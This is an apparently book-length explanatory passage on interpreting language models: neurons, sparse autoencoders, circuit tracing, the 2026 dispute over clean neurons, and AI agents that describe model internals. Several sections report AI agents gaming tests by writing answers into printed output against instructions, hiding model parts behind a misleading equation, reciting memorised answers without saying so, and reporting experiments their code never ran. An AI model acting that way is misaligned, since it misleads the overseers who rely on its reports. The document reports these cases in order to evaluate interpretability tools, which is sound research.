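A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "she" can include information about a woman named in the previous sentence. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately and contains the neurons.

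Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a unit that takes in numbers from several other units and outputs a single number, its activation. In a language model, every neuron also has a fixed list of output weights. The layer multiplies these weights by the activation and adds the result to the token's own list of numbers, which later layers can use. A researcher can therefore study a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it or by finding which next words its output makes more likely.

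Researchers who looked at the texts that activated individual neurons kept finding neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. They call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work:

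| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooking** | 0 | 1 |
| **Chess** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Someone can tell all three subjects apart by reading both neurons together, but someone who studies only neuron 1 will find texts about French and texts about chess, and may search for a connection without finding one. Representing the extra concept causes occasional confusion, because a text about French cooking gives activations of 1 and 1, which look like a strong case of chess. If such texts are rare, the network still benefits from the arrangement.

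### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Engineers record the activations of one layer on a great many texts, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations by adding up a few patterns from a large collection. These patterns are the features. For a recorded list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates how active each feature is (fᵢ), multiplies each feature's pattern by this number, and adds the results to get a rebuilt list x̂. Training minimises

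loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of all the features' nonnegative activities, which favors using few features. The engineer sets λ, which works much like the penalty C for extra parts in a readable model. A higher λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

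Suppose the autoencoder for the two-neuron network has a feature for each of the three subjects. It can rebuild the activations for chess, 0.7 and 0.7, by using either the chess feature at a strength of 1 or French and cooking at 0.7 each. Both are accurate, but the first has a penalty of 1 × λ and the second 1.4 × λ, so training favours the correct reading. For a text about French cooking, however, training favours the wrong reading, because the chess feature alone has a penalty of 1.4 × λ, while the two correct features have a combined penalty of 2 × λ. The method relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, and it makes mistakes where that assumption fails.

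The autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't name them. To name one, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. If they are all about chess openings, she might name the feature "chess". She can then test the name by writing new passages, with and without chess, and checking which ones activate the feature. She can also strengthen the feature while the model runs and see whether the model starts to write about chess. If she skips these tests, she may miss that weaker activations follow a different pattern.

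The features looked like a large improvement over neurons when Anthropic tried this on a small language model in 2023. A rater scored, out of 14, how well a single idea explained both the texts that activated a neuron or feature and its effect on the output. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

But large models have many features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of network to extract up to 30 million of them from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. At one minute each, naming them all would take a person about 250 working years, so laboratories leave most of the naming to language models.

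The rebuilt activations also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the versions rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time usually makes a language model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though the equivalent amount of computing is hard to calculate precisely. A person who reads only the features may therefore miss much of what the model has learned.

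A researcher may also find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps failed in the same way. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, and a random network is an obvious one. If the random network's features look just as sensible, being able to give a feature a sensible name is weak evidence about the trained network.

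### Tracing a circuit

The names of features do not show how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a method for this in March 2025. It traces the circuit, meaning the chain of features through which the model gets from one prompt to one output token:

1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the original on a prompt, and add to the replacement whatever it gets wrong there, so that it gives exactly the same output.
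3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors from step 2 and the possible next tokens. Its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least, and group features with similar meanings.
5. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

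The replacement in step 1 is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP and has to predict what comes out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well as its own, which makes the graphs much simpler. The loss again combines accuracy with a penalty:

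loss = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × its activation)

Here y is the real output of an MLP and ŷ is the predicted one. The first sum covers all layers and the second covers all features. Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

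To make step 3 manageable, the researchers hold attention fixed, so that information moves between tokens just as it did in the original run. The direct contribution of one feature to another is then a simple product:

arrow from feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the arrow has a value of 3. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming arrows, so for this one prompt each feature's input works like an additive model of everything before it.

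Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. With the usual settings, step 4 keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher explores it in an interactive viewer, follows the strongest paths, and groups the features into perhaps a dozen boxes that fit on a page.

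In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to a feature for writing "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that begins with N also raise the probability of "DAG".

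The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph, although the model had to take account of it to leave out a second N. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention. Their method holds attention fixed, so the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. A reader who took the graph as complete would conclude, probably wrongly, that "National" hardly mattered.

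The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) has a well-known example of step 5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". If this is correct, the model takes two steps, and changing the first should change the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but it doesn't show that this is the only route. The graph also has a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin.

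### The hours behind each graph

When Anthropic announced the method, it said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. In the companion paper, the researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, whether or not it works, each success takes about 12 hours. The true figure may be lower because researchers can abandon a hopeless graph early, or higher for people who, unlike these researchers, did not build the tools.

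Researchers also have to train the transcoder before they can study any circuits. Ameisen and colleagues say the up-front expense and effort could be significant, but justify them by the number of circuits that people can then study. The hours of reading are not spread across circuits in this way, because each graph covers only one prompt. An engineer who understands the Dallas prompt has learned something about how the model can find a capital, but she needs more graphs to know whether it does the same for other states or in French.

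The researchers also tried to read the replacement's weights directly, which would give a global account. This was often harder because the weights include many connections that play no part in real prompts, but it worked for the addition of small numbers. Other researchers are trying to get smaller circuits by training language models with few connections from the start.

### A graph of a different model

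The features in an attribution graph belong to the replacement model, so people have to check whether the graph explains the original model faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues check this in more than one way.

The researchers first compared outputs. Their largest replacement for the 18-layer model, with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and no corrections, chose the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the replacement could not substitute for the original.

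The corrections in step 2 make the outputs match exactly for a single prompt, so readers can't learn anything from the match. The lender's summary, for example, always adds 0.20 for a late payment. For an applicant with both warning signs, it gives 0.40 while the model gives 0.60, and adding an "error" of 0.20 makes it exactly right. But if someone then removes the late payment, the corrected summary gives 0.40 and the model gives 0.20. Changing the input reveals that the two warning signs reinforce each other, which the correction had hidden.

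Step 5 does the same for a language model. The researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the changes generally matched the predictions in direction and kind, with some deviations. A reader can also check how much of the output comes from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. If the strongest paths run through them, the graph leaves out an important part of the computation.

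These checks take time, but they test claims about a model's internal mechanisms, which comparing outputs cannot do. Anthropic's researchers can test a suspected mechanism by changing it because they have the model, which the outsiders who argued about COMPAS did not.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

All this work aims to replace neurons with something more readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons never needed replacing. He had helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, which he now thinks he misread. For instance, he says the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

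Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the cause of the mixing, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead.

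His evidence for language models is more preliminary. Neurons can have positive and negative activations, and Cammarata counts these separately, as two "poles". He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining irregularities to neurons that extend their original job to related ones as they learn. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end of this process might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

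He warns that the percentages depend on how raters define one job and whether they include weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict rater could call these separate jobs.

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported Goodfire's measurements of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model runs only some of its MLPs, called experts, for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

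Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the vaguer description "American places" would probably still separate its passages from random ones. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore contain much, but not all, of what matters about strong activations. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

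Two pieces of work from outside Goodfire support the return to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and had traced circuits through neurons directly. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the results of a fellowship at Anthropic in which they studied what neurons add to the model's computation as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it has a consistent effect even though the questions that activate it look unrelated.

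Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, though these generally stand for related concepts. Someone who wants to know where a model stores a fact can read the neurons involved, but has to read many of them.

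The objections to Cammarata mostly concern how much clean neurons would achieve. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) summarises Nanda's view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Nanda calls the work interesting but says it does not significantly change the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

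Potts made the complaint about a hunch before the November measurements appeared, so it has lost some force. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that such difficulties had led them to give up ambitious reverse engineering and work instead on specific problems where they could measure progress.

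A test on 23 open models suggests that the number of neurons to read for each token increases with model size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each model must keep per token if its error may rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even Goodfire's share of 7.8 per cent means 320 neurons in each layer, or 12,800 per token in a model with 40 layers.

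Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but something like it in the lists of numbers that carry information between layers. If so, a reader could understand each neuron and still have trouble following the information that passes between them.

If neurons were clean enough to read directly, an engineer with one question about one prompt would not have to train a replacement model or check that it behaves like the original. Ameisen and colleagues mentioned this option in 2025, but found that transcoders gave clearer and smaller circuits, enough to justify the extra work. Arora and colleagues' result makes the choice between neurons and transcoders less obvious. With either method, the engineer still has to prune the graph, name its parts and test it by intervening, and none of these studies reports that reading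 neurons takes fewer hours.

An auditor who has to rule out dangerous behaviour gains less. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4 per cent is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. Even a neuron with a good description can have a rare second role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes. An engineer studying an ordinary prompt can usually ignore such a role, but it could be what the auditor is looking for.

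## Using AI systems to read other models

Large language models have too many neurons and features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models do most of this work. The computing costs far less than a researcher's time, but the descriptions may be wrong, so someone still has to check them.

### Naming neurons automatically

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Nick Cammarata, who now argues that most neurons are readable as they are, had the initial idea. The method has three steps for each neuron:

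1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts, and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

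Suppose a neuron's activations for the words "my", "old", "rook" and "gambit" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. The simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 from the description "names of chess pieces". The correlation is 0.87, a very good score, although the description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron.

OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the average score for one layer as 0.147. When the researchers searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718. This suggests that the low scores came partly from describing neurons one at a time, though the search chose the combinations for their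 high scores.

A description can also predict when a neuron is active without showing what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might tell the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2's output changes:

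score = 1 − (change in output with the predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one no more useful than the average scores 0. This test takes much more computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about, checking whether each neuron responded to everything that fitted its description and nothing else, and whether the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even these descriptions had high error rates, and there was little evidence that the neurons had the expected effects.

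### The price of a score

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed two cheaper tests. In detection, a language model uses the description to pick out which texts in a mixed set should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some words highlighted and judges whether those are the words the description refers to. Both cost at least five times less than simulation. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The cheaper tests therefore match human scores about as well as simulation does, or better, but none of the three is a close substitute for a person's judgement.

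*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) puts the cost of detection at about $588 per 100,000 features with an ordinary open language model, and $58 with a scorer called Jev. At these prices, a laboratory could score the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku for roughly $176,000 or $17,000. Writing the descriptions costs extra, but the total is small compared with the salary for the 250 years it would take to name the features by hand.

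### Agents that test their own descriptions

A description written in a single attempt depends on which texts researchers happened to collect, so a careful researcher tests it on new passages. An agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its next step, can also run these tests.

In 2023, researchers at MIT built AI agents to explain other AI systems and tested them on artificial functions whose correct descriptions were already known. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* gives the example of an artificial neuron that responds to ground transport. An agent might notice that the neuron responds strongly to "car", compare cars with planes and boats, and conclude that it responds to road transport, because the agent never tried "train". The agents did better than earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, often because they sampled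 too little in irregular parts of a function.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a more thorough version called InterpAgent. It starts with one or more descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them all through the model. It then scores the description on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups of texts. The agent revises the description based on its weakest scores and tests it again. If two descriptions with different meanings do equally well, it reports both and labels the feature polysemantic.

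In one case, a feature was initially described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but texts written to fit that description activated it no more than control texts did. The agent then found that the description had left out the main pattern, informal French. Texts based on the agent's best revision activated the feature much more strongly than the controls did.

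Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the initial one for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages can't show that revisions are better than the first attempt, because the agent had up to four revised descriptions and only one initial description. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance, or less often if some runs stopped before the fourth revision. Claude's result is barely above 80 per cent, on only 60 features, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it.

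The tests are also noisy. Two of the French descriptions were worded almost identically, yet texts written for one activated the feature more than the controls did, and texts written for the other activated it less than the controls. With 12 texts in each group, an agent can easily keep the worse of two descriptions.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* compares methods more directly, by measuring how accurately their final descriptions predict activations. Its agents also form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them. On features that are hard to interpret, where people most need help, their descriptions were 7.7 per cent more accurate than those of existing methods, a modest gain. The agents also found that a feature that had puzzled the researchers responds to parallels between ideas.

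InterpAgent makes 13 calls to a language model per feature instead of one, and takes about three minutes instead of seven seconds. It costs 34 times as much, but 1,000 features still cost only $6 with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the same number would cost $124 with GPT-5.4.

The agent can also search for features, so people don't have to know where to look. A user supplies groups of texts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages, and the agent looks for features that are more active in one group. The researchers tried this on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had earlier spent about a day finding four neurons that help the model close quotation marks correctly. The search found two of them in under two minutes. Because it compared single with double quotation marks and looks only for differences, it missed a neuron that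 responds to both. The user still has to think of the right groups.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). These rebuild an activation from a paragraph of text, whereas sparse autoencoders use a few numbered features that somebody must name afterwards.

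It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the list of numbers that the model under study has computed for one token, and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to work out the numbers. The researchers train both to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of numbers, AV(h) is the verbalizer's text, and AR(AV(h)) is the list that the reconstructor produces from that text. The loss is the squared difference between the two lists, averaged over many activations.

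Both models begin as copies of the model under study. A plain copy writes nonsense when given an activation, because it has never received one as input. The researchers therefore first train the pair on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards it for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

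The researchers report the result as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In this formula, h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pair scores 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The score uses squared distances, which makes the errors look smaller. At 0.7, the rebuilt activation is typically still 55 per cent as far from the real one as the average activation is, so the text leaves out a good deal of what the model computed.

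The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Two language models could in principle develop a code that only they can decode, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it must rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

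The verbalizer's descriptions can suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. With a tool that only answers specific questions, they would have had to guess the cause first.

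### False details in the descriptions

The verbalizer also sometimes produces false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, it mentioned a chronicle that the text did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such statements against the original texts. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details such as names and quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the explained variance rose.

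The reconstructor, which rebuilds an activation from its description, helps only a little in checking whether the description is true. Deleting a true statement usually makes the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one, but the difference is too unreliable to determine whether a particular statement is true.

Researchers want the verbalizer to produce statements such as "the model thinks the user is Russian". They can't check these by reading the text, as they can with statements about the text itself. The rules about themes and repetition come from statements about texts, and may not hold for statements about what a model is thinking. The verbalizer is also a black box, and could add a plausible inference that the original model never made.

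Researchers have to run an experiment to test a statement of this kind. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break suggested that it was already planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, but the results still show that the plan in the description was connected to what the model wrote.

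Users of the tool don't have to learn to read attribution graphs or lists of features, but it needs a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation would produce half a million tokens, as much text as several novels. The researchers consider processing every token impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. People therefore read the descriptions of a few chosen tokens, or have another language model search through the rest, which can also make mistakes.

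### Models that AI agents design for each other

Agents can also build readable models themselves. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex invent models that predict a number from a table of data. Each model had to predict well and print a text from which a language model could work out its behaviour. The agents repeatedly wrote a model, measured both qualities and revised the code, producing 467 models in nine runs. The researchers say anyone could repeat the Claude Code experiments with three months of a $100 subscription.

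The researchers measured how well the models predict on 65 datasets. To measure readability, they wrote 200 tests similar to the simulation and counterfactual tasks used with people. GPT-4o saw only a model's printed text and answered questions such as what the model predicts for a given input, which input matters most, or what value would produce a given output. The agents could use 43 of the tests while they worked, and the researchers held back the other 157 until afterwards.

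| Model | Share of the 157 new tests passed | Prediction rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| **TabPFN, a large neural network** | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| **HingeEBM, designed by Claude Code** | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| **TinyDTDepth2, a decision tree with four end points** | 0.71 | 0.59 |

HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o could answer four times as many questions about it as about TabPFN. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50 and TabPFN's to about zero. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

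Several agents, especially Codex at its highest effort setting, cheated by writing test answers into the printed text, which the researchers had told them not to do. Their models did very well on the 43 tests the agents had seen and much worse on the 157 new ones. HingeEBM's 0.71 comes from the new tests, so memorised answers cannot explain it.

Another problem is that HingeEBM's printed text leaves out parts of the model. The model fits lines that bend at certain points, and if these leave enough error, it adds an explainable boosting machine to correct them. The text contains only a single linear equation, without the bends or the correction, under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is the name of a simpler kind of model.

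In an example Singh and colleagues give with artificial data, one input, x₂, raises the outcome by 1.5 per unit above zero and by only 0.3 per unit below it. The printed equation uses 1.54 everywhere. If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are zero, the true outcome is −0.6, but the equation gives −3.2. The hidden part of the model corrects for the change at zero, so the actual prediction should be much closer to the truth. Someone who relied on the equation would be badly wrong about the model's predictions in such cases.

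The equation is therefore an explanation of HingeEBM, and a reader has to check it like any other explanation. The tests reveal a difference between the equation and the model only if they include an input on which the two clearly disagree. Part of HingeEBM's apparent advantage comes from printing a simple equation while making its predictions with a more complicated model, as several of the other designs also do. The small decision tree has no hidden predictor and passes just as many tests, but its predictions are much worse.

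Nobody has tested whether people find these models readable. The explainable boosting machine, which its designers meant people to read, passed only 49 per cent of the new tests in one comparison. GPT-4o had to read it as long tables of numbers, whereas a person would look at its curves. How well GPT-4o can read a model may therefore be a poor guide to how well people can, and vice versa.

The designs seem to help AI agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave them to four agents answering research questions about 13 datasets, and had GPT-4o grade the results against analyses by experts. The average grade rose by 73 per cent for the weakest agent and by 8 per cent for the strongest. Pointing the agents to two older collections of readable models made little difference, so the improvement came from more than a reminder to use such models.

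### Analysing a model or remembering the answer

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why an agent that reproduces experts' findings may not have done the experts' work. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that researchers had already described. The agent had to use standard tools to work out what each part did, then group the parts that did the same job. GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

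The agent often agreed with the experts, but Claude could already give at least one of the answers from memory. In the task for that circuit, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit, without any experiments, it listed the parts and their functions. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper, so someone who read only its report would not have noticed. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

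To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell sharply once α went above 0.7. Noise would not have affected answers based only on memory, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it recalled what the noise obscured. Claude may therefore have combined recall with analysis.

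More independence did not clearly help either. The agent used its tools about 14 times for each part, but did no better overall than Claude in a single attempt with a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues think the comparison is unfair to the agent because it covers only the final answers, not the agent's work testing them on new examples.

The published answers may also be wrong. Researchers had described one part of a circuit as attending to the previous token, but the agent's answer contradicted this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the part attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the published description would have counted its answer as a mistake.

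One proposed test needs no published answer. If two parts do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. This gives a score for how well a proposed grouping fits the model. On the circuit that Claude remembered, the experts' published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings −0.28. The agent was also well behind the experts on two other circuits and about level with them on two more. An agent can't pass this test by reciting a paper, but the test checks only which parts belong together, so the agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

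### The work of reviewing

Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. General coding agents could already investigate a circuit when asked, but their reports were sometimes false in ways that only the code revealed. One agent reported that it had switched parts of a model off to see what changed, though its code contained no such test. Another claimed to have validated a part of a circuit, but it had only checked that the part was on the list it started with.

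To catch such errors, a reviewer must read the code as well as the report, which takes much longer. Tan and his colleagues are building an agent to do this. It checks whether the code carries out the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold in new situations. The last check is the hardest, because human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

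How much people need to review depends on how they will use the results. Suppose an agent names 1,000 features for $6. A researcher who spends five minutes checking each name needs 83 hours, or about two working weeks. She could check a random 50 in about four hours. But even if all 50 are right, nearly 6 per cent of the names could plausibly still be wrong, and she would not know which ones.

Wrong feature names hardly matter to an engineer who looks up a few features and checks them herself. But an auditor who searches the names for "deception" and finds nothing may have missed a relevant feature that was named incorrectly.

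## Whether the tools help engineers and AI investigators

An accurate description of a model is useful only if it helps someone find a fault or predict what the model will do. To test whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare how well people or AI agents do the same job with and without it. The best-known studies of working data scientists lack that comparison. Newer tests with AI agents include it, and agents without the tools often do as well as agents with them.

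### Data scientists looking for planted faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong with their models. They built these problems into an exercise using data about American incomes in 1994, and gave it to 11 data scientists along with a trained model and a tool for examining it. Six had an additive model and its curves, and the other five had a model made of many decision trees, with SHAP to divide each prediction among the inputs. Everyone also had a printed tutorial.

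| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| **The data are too old for use today** | 10 of 11 |
| **The model needs improving, judging from 20 of its mistakes** | 8 of 11 |
| **Ages of a tenth of the high earners replaced with the average, 38** | 4 of 11 |
| **Education recorded twice, in two inputs** | 3 of 11 |
| **Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges** | 3 of 11 |
| **One type of employer entered under three names** | 1 of 11 |

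The last four results are poor considering that the researchers' questions pointed participants to the right inputs. They asked everyone how age was related to income, for example, and seven people still missed the problem with the ages. The data scientist in Wortman Vaughan's account who accepted that being exactly 38 raised income was looking at this planted fault. We can learn little about the tools from the best result, since nobody needs a plot to suspect that a model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present.

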